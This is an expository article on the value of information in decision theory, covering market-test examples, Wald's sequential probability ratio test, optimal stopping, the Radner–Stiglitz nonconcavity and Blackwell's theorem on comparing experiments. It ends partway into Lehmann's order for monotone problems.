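# The Value of Information: How Much to Learn, What to Learn and From Which Source

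## The decision problem and the worth of a signal

In decision theory and economics, the value of information is how much a piece of information improves the expected result of a decision. Statisticians studied an early form of the problem in the 1940s, asking how many observations to make before acting. Economists and others have since also asked what an observation should reveal, where to get it and how long to wait for it.

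Suppose a company has developed a product and must launch it or drop it without knowing whether it would sell. The company could decide at once, but a market test would help. After one test, it could run the same test again, test for something different, or hire a consultant with their own method. Every test takes money and time, and may not change the company's decision.

### The parts of a decision problem

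The *state* is the unknown fact on which the outcome of an action depends. In the launch example, the two states are that the product would succeed and that it would fail. An *action* is something the decider can do, and a *payoff* is a number for how good an action is in a given state. Launching has a payoff of +100 if the product would succeed and −100 if it would fail, and dropping the product has a payoff of 0 in either state. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the decider gives to the states before learning anything more. With two states, the probability of success, p, is enough to specify the prior.

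A *source* is anything that produces signals whose probabilities depend on the state. Statisticians call it an experiment, even when it is an opinion poll or a colleague's judgement. A *signal* is one result from a source, and the *posterior* is the set of probabilities that the decider holds after seeing it. Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

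The denominator is the overall probability of the signal, which comes from adding up P(signal | state) × P(state) over all the states.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, described such a problem as a game of four moves between the decider and chance. The decider picks a source, possibly the "null" source of not asking at all. Chance picks the signal, the decider picks an action, and chance picks the state. The decider solves the game backwards. For each signal a source could produce, the decider finds the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior, then averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its signal. The decider picks the source with the highest average after accounting for the cost of asking.

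The first worked case concerns an electronic component that may need adjusting by hand before it goes into a larger system. The prior probability that it needs no adjustment is 0.7. The only available test is expensive and fallible, giving a favourable result with probability 0.7 if the component needs no adjustment and 0.2 if it does. A favourable result raises the probability that no adjustment is needed to 0.891, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.466. An engineer who ran the test would therefore leave the component alone after a favourable result and adjust it after an unfavourable one. But running the test is a mistake, because it gives an expected utility of 76 once its expense is included, while adjusting the component without testing gives 82.

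### The value formula

Write V(p) for the best expected payoff that the decider can get at belief p. Launching has an expected payoff of 100p − 100(1 − p), so in the launch example

V(p) = max(0, 200p − 100)

The value of a source is the expected payoff of the best decision made with its signal, minus that of the best decision made without it. If signal s arrives with probability P(s) and leads to the posterior p(s), then

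value of the source = sum over all signals of P(s) × V(p(s)) − V(p)

Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), contain about the simplest possible case. Two states are equally likely, an action earns 1 if it matches the state and 0 if it does not, and a signal is right with probability q. Guessing without the signal earns 1/2 on average and following it earns q, so the signal is worth q − 1/2.

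The formula leaves out the cost of the source. Raiffa and Schlaifer call its result the *expected value of sample information*, and they subtract the expected cost of the source to get the net gain of sampling. The subtraction is valid only if the payoff of the action and the cost of learning are additive on a single scale. Money works if an extra unit of it matters equally over the whole range at stake. Other units can work too. The director of a clinic who is considering a new drug might measure both the benefit of the decision and the cost of a longer trial in patients cured. A scientist estimating a physical constant might be willing to make ten more observations for each unit reduction in squared error.

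An ideal source would reveal the state exactly, and its value is the *expected value of perfect information*. With such a source, the company would launch only products that succeed and would expect 100p. At p = 0.5 it expects nothing without the source, so perfect information is worth 50. At p = 0.7 it expects 40 from launching without the source, so perfect information is worth 70 − 40 = 30. This 30 also equals the 0.3 chance that the product fails times the 100 the company would have saved by dropping it. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the 100 an opportunity loss, and they show that the expected value of perfect information always equals the expected opportunity loss of the best immediate action. No real source can be worth more than perfect information, so at p = 0.7 the company can turn down any market research priced above 30 without looking at the details.

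### Three tests for one launch

Real sources fall short of perfection in different ways. Three that the company might use are these:

- The *balanced source* is right 80% of the time in either state.
- The *success-revealing source* reports success with probability 0.6 if the product would succeed, and never otherwise. A report is proof of success, while the lack of one is only mildly bad news.
- The *failure-revealing source* raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if the product would fail, and never otherwise. A stress test that finds a fatal defect in 60% of bad designs, and never finds one in a good design, would be of this kind.

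Take the balanced source at a prior of 0.7. It indicates success with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. By Bayes' rule the posterior is then 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.903, and launching has an expected payoff of 80.6. It indicates failure with probability 0.38, and the posterior is then 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.368. Launching at that belief would lose 26.3 on average, so the company drops the product and gets 0. The expected payoff with the test is 0.62 × 80.6 + 0.38 × 0 = 50. Without the test it is 40, so the test is worth 10. The same steps for all three sources give:

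| Source (prior 0.7) | Signal | Probability of signal | Posterior of success | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | success | 0.62 | 0.903 | launch | 80.6 |
| | failure | 0.38 | 0.368 | drop | 0 |
| Success-revealing | report | 0.42 | 1 | launch | 100 |
| | no report | 0.58 | 0.483 | drop | 0 |
| Failure-revealing | alarm | 0.18 | 0 | drop | 0 |
| | no alarm | 0.82 | 0.854 | launch | 70.7 |

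The next table has the values of the sources at this prior and at two others.

| Value of one signal | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Failure-revealing source | 2 | 30 | 18 |
| Balanced source | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Success-revealing source | 18 | 30 | 2 |

At even odds the company has no reason to prefer one test to another. At a probability of 0.7 the failure-revealing source is worth nine times as much as the success-revealing one, and at 0.3 the ratio is reversed. This is because the company's choice without a test depends on the probability.

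At a belief of 0.7, the company would launch without a signal, and its only possible mistake is launching a product that fails, which costs 30 on average. The failure-revealing source prevents 60% of those mistakes and never stops a good product, so it is worth 18. The balanced source prevents 80% of them, which saves 24, but it also stops one good product in five, which costs 14. With the success-revealing source, the belief after no report is 0.483, just below the point at which launching is worthwhile. The company therefore drops every product that gets no report, which saves 30 by avoiding all the failures but costs 28 by losing 40% of the successes.

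The value of a source depends on payoffs as well as beliefs. If a failed launch costs 300 instead of 100 and the prior stays at 0.5, the success-revealing source is still worth 30, but the balanced source falls to 10 and the failure-revealing source to 0. The failure-revealing source is worth nothing because even after no alarm, the chance of success is 0.714, which is too low to justify a launch. In an exercise by Liang with three states and two sources, changing which action is better in one state reverses the ranking of the sources. Some pairs of sources have the same ranking in every decision problem, a relation called Blackwell dominance after the statistician David Blackwell, but none of the three launch tests dominates another.

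### Why the best payoff is convex in belief

The graph of V(p) for the launch example is flat at 0 up to p = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 100 at p = 1. The company is indifferent at the kink. A signal leads to one of several posteriors, and their average, weighted by probability, is always the prior. For the balanced source, this is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.7. The expected payoff with the source is the height at the prior of a straight line joining the points on the graph at the two posteriors. That height is 50, while the graph's height at the prior is 40, so the value of the source is 10.

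The line can never pass below the graph because V is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The expected payoff of each action is a linear function of belief. V is the highest of these functions at each belief, and the highest of several linear functions is always convex. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) gives this argument for any finite number of states. Because V is convex, the value of information is never negative. Intuitively, the decider can always ignore the signal and do what they would have done anyway. Both arguments depend on the assumptions so far, that the decider updates by Bayes' rule, maximises expected payoff and gets the signal without paying for it.

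When all the posteriors fall on one straight piece of the graph, the line lies along the graph and the value is zero. Suppose the company starts at a prior of 0.75 and considers the success-revealing source. A report would raise its belief to 1, and getting no report would lower it to 0.545. Both changes are large, but the company launches either way, so the source is worth nothing to it. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general rule that information has zero value exactly when some action that is best at the prior remains best at every posterior that can occur.

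They illustrate it with two states and three useful actions. The first action pays 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, the safe action pays 2 in both, and the third pays 0 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. A fourth action pays nothing in either state, so it is never the best choice. The safe action is best whenever the probability of the second state lies between 1/3 and 4/5. A source that moves the decider's belief in the second state from 0.5 to either 0.35 or 0.75 is worthless, because the safe action remains best.

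The same paper shows how the value of a small amount of information depends on the decider's position. In its example, the owner of a valuable good can insure it against total loss for a fixed fee plus a premium that rises with the cover. The owner will learn that the probability of loss is either ε above or ε below the prior, with equal chances, where ε is small.

- If the prior is well below the level at which insurance becomes attractive (about one third, with the numbers in the paper), the news changes nothing and is worth nothing.
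- If the owner is exactly undecided between insuring and not insuring, the value is proportional to ε.
- If the owner already has insurance and can adjust the amount of cover, the value is proportional to ε². The news shifts the best cover only a little, and the old cover was nearly as good.

In the launch example, a signal that moves belief by 0.01 either way is worth 1 to a company at p = 0.5 and 0 to a company at p = 0.7. Where the best action shifts smoothly with belief, as the amount of cover does for an owner who already has insurance, even a signal that barely moves belief is worth something. Liang considers a forecaster who must name a number and loses the square of the error. If the forecaster's prior and the signal's noise are normal with variances A and B, the signal is worth A² / (A + B), which is small when the noise is large but never zero.

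Adding an option can raise or lower the value of information. Suppose that a buyer offers the company 20 for the design, whatever its prospects. At a prior of 0.5 the offer lowers the value of perfect information from 50 to 40, because the company can now earn 20 without knowing the state. At a prior of 0.7 the offer raises the value from 30 to 36, because a company that knows the product would fail can now sell the design instead of dropping it. De Lara proves that information is worth at least as much in one problem as in another, at every prior and for every source, if and only if the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate decision made in parallel, whose payoff adds to the second's. Such a decision could be whether to build a factory for the product, with a payoff of its own.

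### Four things to choose

The value formula applies to a given source of information. A decider who is free to look for information must make four decisions, which overlap in practice.

The first is the *amount*, meaning how many signals to take from a source or how precise they are in total. Only the amount varies in Raiffa and Schlaifer's first example of a family of experiments, in which a buyer must accept or reject a lot of 1,000 items and experiment i consists of drawing and inspecting i of them. Whether to run the balanced test a second or a tenth time is also a choice of amount. This was the first kind of choice that statisticians analysed.

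*Content* refers to which states a signal separates and how strongly it does so in each direction. A company that designs its own market research can set a high bar for a favourable result, so that such a result is close to proof of success, or a low bar, so that an unfavourable result is close to proof of failure. A company that cannot design its own research must choose a *source* from those available, such as one of the three tests. It needs to know its prior to choose well.

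The last is the *moment* to stop learning and act. Suppose waiting for a test result lets a competitor in and cuts the payoff of a successful launch from 100 to 80. At a prior of 0.7, the balanced test then gives an expected payoff of 0.56 × 80 − 0.06 × 100 = 38.8, less than the 40 from launching today. The failure-revealing test gives 0.7 × 80 − 0.12 × 100 = 44, so the company should wait for it.

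## The 1940s: how many observations to take before acting

The simplest approach is to decide in advance how many observations to take. Suppose the company can run the balanced test as often as it likes, and that the results are independent given the state, so that once the state is known, one result does not change the probabilities of the next. At a prior of 0.5, the company should follow the majority of the results. One test leads to the right decision with probability 0.8 and is worth 30. Three tests raise the probability to 0.896 and the value to 39.6.

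Two tests are worth 30, the same as one. After one favourable result, the company's belief is 0.8 and it would launch. A second favourable result confirms that choice, and an unfavourable one brings the belief back to 0.5, where launching and dropping are equally good. The second test therefore never gives the company a reason to change the decision it would make after the first. For the same reason, four tests are worth no more than three.

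If each test costs 3, the company nets 27 from one test, 24 from two, 30.6 from three and 29.2 from five, so the best fixed number is three. But the first two results agree with probability 0.68, and then the third cannot change the majority. If the company cancels the third test in those cases, it makes the same decisions with an average of 2.32 tests and nets 32.6.

### A complaint about wasted ammunition

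Wartime weapons testing made this kind of waste expensive. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University advised the US military during the Second World War. Milton Friedman, an economist in the group, later described a typical problem in which the Navy has two designs for a projectile and fires them in pairs, noting each time which did better. The standard advice was to fix the number of pairs, say 1,000, and prefer the first design if it won more than 53% of them and the second if the first won fewer than 47%. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds.

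Wallis suspected that a test that often ended early could be better overall than the standard one, even if it was worse when run to its full length. He and Friedman made some progress on the idea in 1943, then took it to Abraham Wald, a more expert mathematical statistician. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what followed. Wald was unenthusiastic at their first meeting. He phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones, meaning more likely to miss a real difference. He phoned again the day after to say that they existed, were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

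Others had used early results to decide whether to continue sampling before Wald did. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald credits Dodge and Romig with an inspection scheme in which the first sample determines whether to draw a second, and describes a 1943 paper by Bartky on repeated sampling as a forerunner. Wald's own theory put no upper limit on the number of observations. Lai writes in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (2009) that a preliminary version of the theory appeared in a restricted report in 1943. Wald published it openly in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

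### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test decides between two possible states, here success and failure. After each signal the company computes the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of all the signals so far if the product would succeed, divided by their probability if it would fail:

L = [P(signal 1 | success) / P(signal 1 | failure)] × [P(signal 2 | success) / P(signal 2 | failure)] × ...

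The ratio L starts at 1, and each new signal multiplies it by a factor. Before starting, the company picks a boundary A below 1 and a boundary B above 1. It launches the product as soon as L is at least B, drops it as soon as L is at most A, and otherwise takes another signal.

With the balanced source, a favourable result multiplies L by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and an unfavourable one divides it by 4, so L depends only on the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable results. If the boundaries are 16 and 1/16, the company stops when one kind of result leads the other by two.

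The boundaries limit the probabilities of error. Any sequence of signals that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable under success as under failure. Adding up all such sequences, the probability of launching a good product must be at least B times the probability of launching a bad one. Write α for the probability of launching a product that would fail and β for the probability of dropping one that would succeed. Then

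α ≤ (1 − β) / B and, by the same argument at the lower boundary, β ≤ A × (1 − α)

These bounds hold for any source whose signals are independent draws. Wald also treated the inequalities as equalities to find boundaries for error rates chosen in advance. Error rates of 5% give B = 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A = 1/19. The approximation ignores *overshoot*, the distance by which L can jump past a boundary. With the balanced source, L jumps from 16 to 64, so a company using 19 and 1/19 would wait for a lead of three. It would err only once in 65 decisions and pay for more tests than its target required.

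Boundaries of 16 and 1/16 involve no overshoot, because L lands on them exactly. The bounds therefore become equations, which give α = β = 1/17, or about 5.9%. The average number of tests follows from what is now called Wald's identity. If the decision to stop depends only on the signals already seen, the expected sum of independent terms is the average term times the expected number of terms. When the product would succeed, each test adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead of favourable over unfavourable signals. The final lead is +2 with probability 16/17 and −2 with probability 1/17, so it averages 1.76. The expected number of tests is therefore 1.76 / 0.6 = 2.94, and by symmetry it is the same when the product would fail.

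| Rule (balanced source, prior 0.5) | Average number of tests | Probability of a wrong decision | Value | Net value at 3 per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 0.200 | 30 | 27 |
| Two tests | 2 | 0.200 | 30 | 24 |
| Three tests | 3 | 0.104 | 39.6 | 30.6 |
| Five tests | 5 | 0.058 | 44.2 | 29.2 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 2.94 | 0.059 | 44.1 | 35.3 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.85 | 0.015 | 48.5 | 33.9 |

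Stopping once one result leads the other by two is almost exactly as reliable as running five tests, but uses 41% fewer tests on average. An exercise in MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) uses a source that is right two times in three. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, a fixed design needs 23 draws, while stopping at a lead of five needs 14.1 on average.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, in both states. Such a test therefore cannot use fewer observations on average when the product is good, even if it takes more when the product is bad.

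The theorem concerns averages, so a particular run can be much longer. If the company waits for a lead of two, the chance that it is still undecided after ten balanced tests is 0.3%. The theorem also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. If the source in the MIT exercise were no better than a coin toss, waiting for a lead of five would take 25 draws on average, more than the fixed design requires.

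### One more draw or none

Wald's test works for any pair of boundaries, and somebody has to choose them. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, derived the choice from the costs of wrong decisions and of sampling. At each stage the decider can stop and take an action, or pay for another observation. Let c be the cost of a signal, and let W(p) be the expected payoff at belief p of a decider who chooses well from then on. With V(p) again the best payoff from acting at once,

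W(p) = max { V(p), −c + sum over all signals of P(s) × W(p(s)) }

W is hard to compute because it appears on both sides of the equation, since the value of one more test depends on what the company would do after it. *Backward induction* solves this by starting from the end. If the company may run at most N tests, it must act when none are left, so W equals V at that point. That gives the value of having one test left, which gives the value of having two left, and so on back to the start. The solution for unlimited sampling is the limit as N grows.

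With the balanced source at a cost of 3 per test, one favourable result raises the company's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, where launching at once pays 60. If only one test is left, its result cannot improve the decision, so running it gives 60 − 3 = 57 and the company should launch. If two tests are left, a favourable result (probability 0.68) makes launching worth 88.2, and an unfavourable one (probability 0.32) returns the belief to 0.5 with one test left, which is worth 27. Running the test then gives 0.68 × 88.2 + 0.32 × 27 − 3 = 65.6, so the company should continue. A company that looked only one test ahead would stop too soon. From the starting belief of 0.5, the expected payoff after testing costs is 27 with a limit of one or two tests, 32.6 with three or four, 34.4 with five, and 35.3 with no limit.

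Without a limit on the number of tests, the company keeps testing at a belief of 0.8 and stops at 0.941, which it reaches with a lead of two. It is indifferent between testing and stopping at a belief of about 0.92 and, by symmetry, at about 0.08. It should keep testing while its belief is between those two values. If the cost of a test doubles to 6, the range narrows to about 0.16 to 0.84. At a cost of 30, it shrinks to a single point, 0.5, where a test is just worth its price.

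Convexity ensures that the region of continued sampling has no gaps. The best plan that begins with another test has a payoff that is convex in belief, for the same reason that V is. Its payoff is lower than that of launching when success is certain and lower than that of dropping when failure is certain. A convex curve that starts below a straight line can cross it only once, so the curve crosses the payoff of launching once and that of dropping once. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proves the lemma that if continuing is ever worthwhile, the beliefs at which it is worthwhile form an interval around the point of indifference between the two actions, and the advantage of continuing never rises as belief moves away from that point. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended the convexity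 property behind the proof to problems with any number of possible decisions, even infinitely many.

The belief region and Wald's test are the same rule, stated in terms of belief and the likelihood ratio L respectively. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after the signals are the odds before them times L. At a prior of 0.5 the odds start at 1, so the belief boundary of 0.92, or odds of 11.7, gives B = 11.7. At a prior of 0.7 the odds start at 2.33, so B falls to 5.0 and A from 0.085 to 0.036. The company should then launch when favourable results lead by two, but drop the product only when unfavourable ones lead by three.

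A company that updates its belief with Bayes' rule can ignore why it stopped collecting observations. Two favourable results in a row lead to a belief of 0.941 whether the company planned to stop there or ran out of money. Parmigiani (2012) explains in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that the stopping rule contributes the same factor to the probability of the data in every state, so the factor cancels.

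### When the count is the only choice

The detailed results of Blackwell and colleagues assume a finite number of actions, observations from random sampling, and a cost that depends only on the number of observations. Their explicit solutions are for two actions and a constant cost per observation. Under these conditions, the decider faces the same future at a given belief, however many observations it took to reach it. The beliefs at which it is best to stop therefore stay fixed, and the decider chooses only when to stop observing.

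This description is adequate for a problem with one source and independent draws, such as firing identical shells or inspecting items from a large lot, but poor when the draws share their errors. If a design flaw makes the balanced test wrong 20% of the time, and the test would be wrong again about the same product, a second run only repeats the first. A hundred runs are then worth 30, the same as one.

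Costs can also depend on more than the number of observations. Wald points out that in agricultural experiments each observation takes so long that making them one at a time could leave the final answer almost worthless. A farmer who must wait a season for every result does better to plant many plots at once, even though some will turn out to be unnecessary. Wald's book therefore allows each stage of an experiment to contain any number of observations, and lets the experimenter choose which variables to observe. In one example, the experimenter compares two unknown means, where observations of the first have a variance of 1 and those of the second a variance of 9. It makes sense to observe the second more often, if the costs allow. Earlier sequential analysis had fixed the order of observation in advance, so the experimenter had no such choice. Statisticians began to study seriously how to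 choose the experiment at each step in 1959.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

A later test can be worth more than an earlier one, whereas the first unit of other goods is usually worth the most. In the launch example, the third test is worth more than the second at a prior of 0.5. At a prior of 0.9, one test is worth nothing, because an unfavourable result from a balanced test lowers the company's belief only to 0.692, and it launches anyway. Two tests are worth 2.8, because two unfavourable results would stop the launch, and five are worth 6.8. At a price of 1 per test, buying one test loses 1, while buying five nets 1.8.

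Weak signals make the effect larger. Consider a test that is right with probability q in either state. At a prior of 0.7, it is worth nothing until q passes 0.7, after which its value is 100q − 70. If q is 0.51, it takes 22 unfavourable results in a row to bring the belief below 0.5, so 21 such tests are worth nothing. In general, the smallest useful number of such tests is the smallest number at which unanimous results could change the decision (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023, *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*).

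Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version in 1984. Under their conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when a person has none. Since the value starts out flat and rises later, its graph cannot be concave, and economists call the result the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity. As the price of information falls, a buyer may therefore go straight from buying none to buying a substantial amount.

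A small increase in t from zero has two effects, and neither changes the payoff to the first order. It slightly shifts the probabilities of the signals, which by itself does not affect the payoff because a decider with no information takes the same action after every signal. It also lets the decider adjust the action to the signal, but the original action was already the best one at the prior, and a small move away from a maximum changes the payoff only to the second order.

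The argument requires the signal probabilities to change smoothly with t at zero, and the best action either to change smoothly too or to stay the same. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed a finite number of states and signals. Hector Chade and Edward Schlee (2002) found conditions under which the result holds without this last restriction, which matters because many economic models use normally distributed signals. Aycinena and colleagues summarise this finding as showing that the nonconcavity is an "extremely robust" feature of settings where information is costly.

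One exception is a decider who is exactly indifferent between two actions, such as the company at a prior of 0.5. The slightest evidence makes such a decider switch abruptly, which violates the condition on the best action. Aycinena and colleagues regard exact indifference as rare in real life.

The other exception depends on how one measures the amount of information. Take the forecaster of the previous section, who loses the square of the error. If the prior variance is A and the signal averages n draws, each with noise variance b, the signal is worth A²n / (An + b). This is concave in n, so the first draw is worth the most. Smoothness fails here because a signal made of very few or very imprecise draws moves the forecast by an amount proportional to the square root of its precision, and the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. If one took the square root of n as the amount, the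 value would start flat, as the theorem requires. A forecaster who pays by the draw should still buy at least a little information if it is cheap enough. In the launch decision at 0.7, by contrast, a sufficiently weak signal almost never changes the action.

Promised information can also remove the flat part. Suppose the company has a prior of 0.9 and knows it will get one free balanced test after deciding whether to buy one. Either test alone would be worthless, but the two together are worth 2.8, so the company should now pay up to 2.8 for the purchased test. At a prior of 0.5, the promise instead makes a purchased test worthless. Two tests together are worth 30, the same as one, so the company should buy none and wait for the free test.

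## 1949 to 1953: comparing sources by what they reveal

The value formula can help a company choose between sources, but only for one prior and one set of payoffs at a time. Someone who designs a test, or buys equipment for many future decisions, may not know either. Around 1949 the mathematicians H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman asked when one source is at least as good as another for every decider, whatever the prior, the possible actions and the payoffs.

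Shapley's *A Tactical Reconnaissance Model* (1949) examined whether to scout a target of unknown worth before a single bombing mission. Scouting can prevent sending a large force to a worthless target or a small force to a valuable one. The balance between these two mistakes varies from target to target, so a scouting method that suits one mission may be poor for the next.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, tied the question to whether one can imitate the weaker source by adding noise to the stronger one, a condition that does not mention decisions.

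### Garbling

A source can be written as a matrix M, with a row for each state and a column for each signal. Each entry is the probability of the signal in that state. The balanced source has the rows (0.8, 0.2) for success and (0.2, 0.8) for failure. A source N is a *garbling* of M if

N = M × Q

where Q has a row for each signal of M, a column for each signal of N, and entries that are never negative and add up to 1 in each row. Q describes someone who sees M's signal and then picks a signal of N at random, with probabilities that depend only on what M showed. Q has no row for the state, so the noise carries no information of its own.

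Suppose an assistant passes on the results of the balanced test but reverses one in four. Q then has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the product is a test that is right 65% of the time. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes a test that comes out good, doubtful or bad with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Recording each doubtful result as good or bad by a coin toss gives a coarser test that is right 75% of the time. The original can't be recovered from the coarser test. At even odds, a good grade in the original raises belief in the first state to 0.857, while the coarser test never raises it above 0.75, and adding noise only pulls beliefs back towards the prior.

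### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem is that source M is at least as valuable as source N in every decision problem if and only if N is a garbling of M. In that case M *Blackwell dominates* N. In 1951 Blackwell proved that M is at least as valuable as any garbling of M, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the converse for sources with a finite number of signals, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

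One direction is easy to prove. Suppose that N = M × Q and that a decider has M. The decider can use Q and M's signal to draw an artificial signal of N, then do whatever someone with N would do. Every action then has the same probability in every state as it would with N, so the expected payoff is the same. The best use of M's signal is therefore at least as good as having N.

For the converse, suppose that N is not a garbling of M. We need to find a decision problem in which N is worth more than M. For finite sources, the compact version of the argument in Wang's *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) runs as follows.

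1. A decision rule is also a matrix, D, whose entries are the probabilities of each action after each signal. The product M × D gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected payoff depends on the rule only through this product, and is linear in it.
2. Take a problem with one action for each signal of N. A decider with N can use the rule "after signal k, take action k", which makes the state-by-state action probabilities equal to N itself.
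3. A decider with M cannot achieve these probabilities. A rule D with M × D = N would be a garbling matrix, and none exists. N therefore lies outside the set of products that M makes feasible.
4. That set is closed, and it is convex because the decider can randomise between two rules. A hyperplane therefore separates it from N. In other words, there is a number for each pair of state and action such that the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by the matching probability, is larger at N than anywhere in M's feasible set.
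5. Dividing each number by the prior probability of its state turns the numbers into payoffs. With these payoffs, N is worth strictly more than M.

The payoffs in the last step come from geometry and may not resemble any that a real decision maker faces. This is one reason so few pairs of sources satisfy the theorem's condition.

The theorem also has a version in terms of beliefs. For any prior that gives every state a positive probability, M dominates N exactly when M's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of N's, meaning that they have the same average but are more spread out. A dominant source therefore has at least as large an information gain, which is the expected fall in Shannon entropy. A larger gain does not imply dominance.

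### The three launch tests

With two states, the comparison reduces to two error probabilities, as Blackwell showed in 1953. One source dominates another if, for every rule based on the other source, it allows a rule with no higher probability of launching a bad product and no higher probability of dropping a good one. A company that simply follows its test has these probabilities:

| Source | Launches a product that would fail | Drops a product that would succeed |
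|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Success-revealing | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failure-revealing | 0.4 | 0 |

A company using the success-revealing test can launch some products without ever launching a bad one. With either of the other two tests, it could avoid bad launches only by launching nothing, because a bad product can produce either result. By the same argument, only the failure-revealing test lets a company drop some products without ever dropping a good one.

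The revealing tests cannot match the balanced one either. With the success-revealing source, the company can cut the probability of dropping a good product from 0.4 to 0.2 by launching half of the products that get no report. But it then launches half of all bad products, compared with a fifth under the balanced test. The failure-revealing source has the same problem with good and bad products reversed. So no two of the three tests can be ranked. This agrees with the table of values in the first section, where the order at a prior of 0.3 is reversed at 0.7.

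Blackwell found a quick check for sources with two signals and two states. If the prior odds are even, one source dominates another exactly when its pair of posteriors encloses the other's. The pairs are 0.2 and 0.8 for the balanced source, 0.286 and 1 for the success-revealing source, and 0 and 0.714 for the failure-revealing source. None encloses another, so no source dominates another. If the success-revealing source caught 75% of good products instead of 60%, its pair would be 0.2 and 1, and it would dominate the balanced source. The company could then imitate the balanced test by recording a favourable result for every report and for a random one in five of the cases without a report.

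### How much the order leaves open

The theorem does sometimes show which source is better. In Blackwell's own application, an investigator knows how common each of two traits is and wants to know if they are linked. The investigator can sample from any of four groups: the people who have the first trait, those who lack it, those who have the second trait, and those who lack it. Suppose 10% of people have one trait and 40% have the other. If the traits are independent, 4% have both, and the alternative is that 6% do. The share of people with the rarer trait who also have the other is then 40% or 60%, while the share of people with the more common trait who also have the rarer one is 10% or 15%. Blackwell proved that it is best to sample from the smallest of the four groups, here the people with the rarer trait, whatever decision the investigator has to make.

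With more than two states, it is even harder for one source to dominate another. Blackwell considered a source that gives a positive result with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states. It does not dominate a second source whose probabilities are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, although the second is almost pure noise. If the states are equally likely, the first source leaves the probability of the middle state at 1/3 after either result, while the second moves it to 0.331 after a positive result and 0.336 after a negative one. Someone exactly undecided about a bet on the middle state therefore gains slightly from the second source and nothing from the first.

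The theorem also gives only a yes or no, and a decider may care more about the size of the loss. The statistician Lucien Le Cam measured how badly one source imitates another by the error in the signal probabilities that remains, in the worst state, after the best attempt at imitation. Wang proves that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this error equals the most that any decider can lose by having the imitating source instead of the one it imitates. The best imitation of the balanced test with the success-revealing one has an error of 0.086. In the launch problem, where a wrong choice costs 100 in either state, a company with the success-revealing test therefore loses at most 8.6 by not having the balanced one, and it loses that much at a prior of 0.714.

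Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, ask instead whether one source is always worth at least some fixed fraction of another. For example, an expert might know for certain half the time whether the product would succeed, and otherwise admit to having no idea. At a prior of 0.5, the expert is worth 25 and the balanced test 30. At 0.8, the expert is worth 10 and the balanced test nothing. Neither is always worth more, but by Kim and Obara's results the expert is worth at least five sixths of the balanced test in every decision problem. The balanced test is not guaranteed any fixed fraction of the expert's value. With two states, their order compares only the most extreme posteriors, so it is much easier to check than Blackwell's. It still does not rank the three launch tests, because each has only two posteriors and the ranges between them overlap without one containing another.

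In most cases, then, which source is better depends on the decision. But sources can sometimes be ranked for all decisions of a certain kind.

### Lehmann's order for ordered states

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that dominance in all decision problems is too strong a requirement for comparing experiments. A location experiment is one whose signal is the unknown number plus noise. Suppose a gauge measures a length with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A gauge with errors spread evenly between −2 and 2 is a garbling of it, because adding or subtracting 1 on a coin toss turns the narrower spread into the wider one. A gauge with errors spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 is not a garbling, because no independent noise produces that spread from the first gauge's. By Blackwell's theorem, there must be some peculiar decision problem in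 which this gauge is better than the first, despite its wider errors.

Lehmann's remedy was to compare sources only on *monotone* problems, in which both the states and the actions have an order. In the version that economists commonly use, if a higher action beats a lower one in some state, it also does so in every higher state. Examples are choosing the intensity of a treatment for an illness of unknown severity, or how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The sources must have the *monotone likelihood ratio* property, which means that the higher the signal, the more likely higher states are relative to lower ones.

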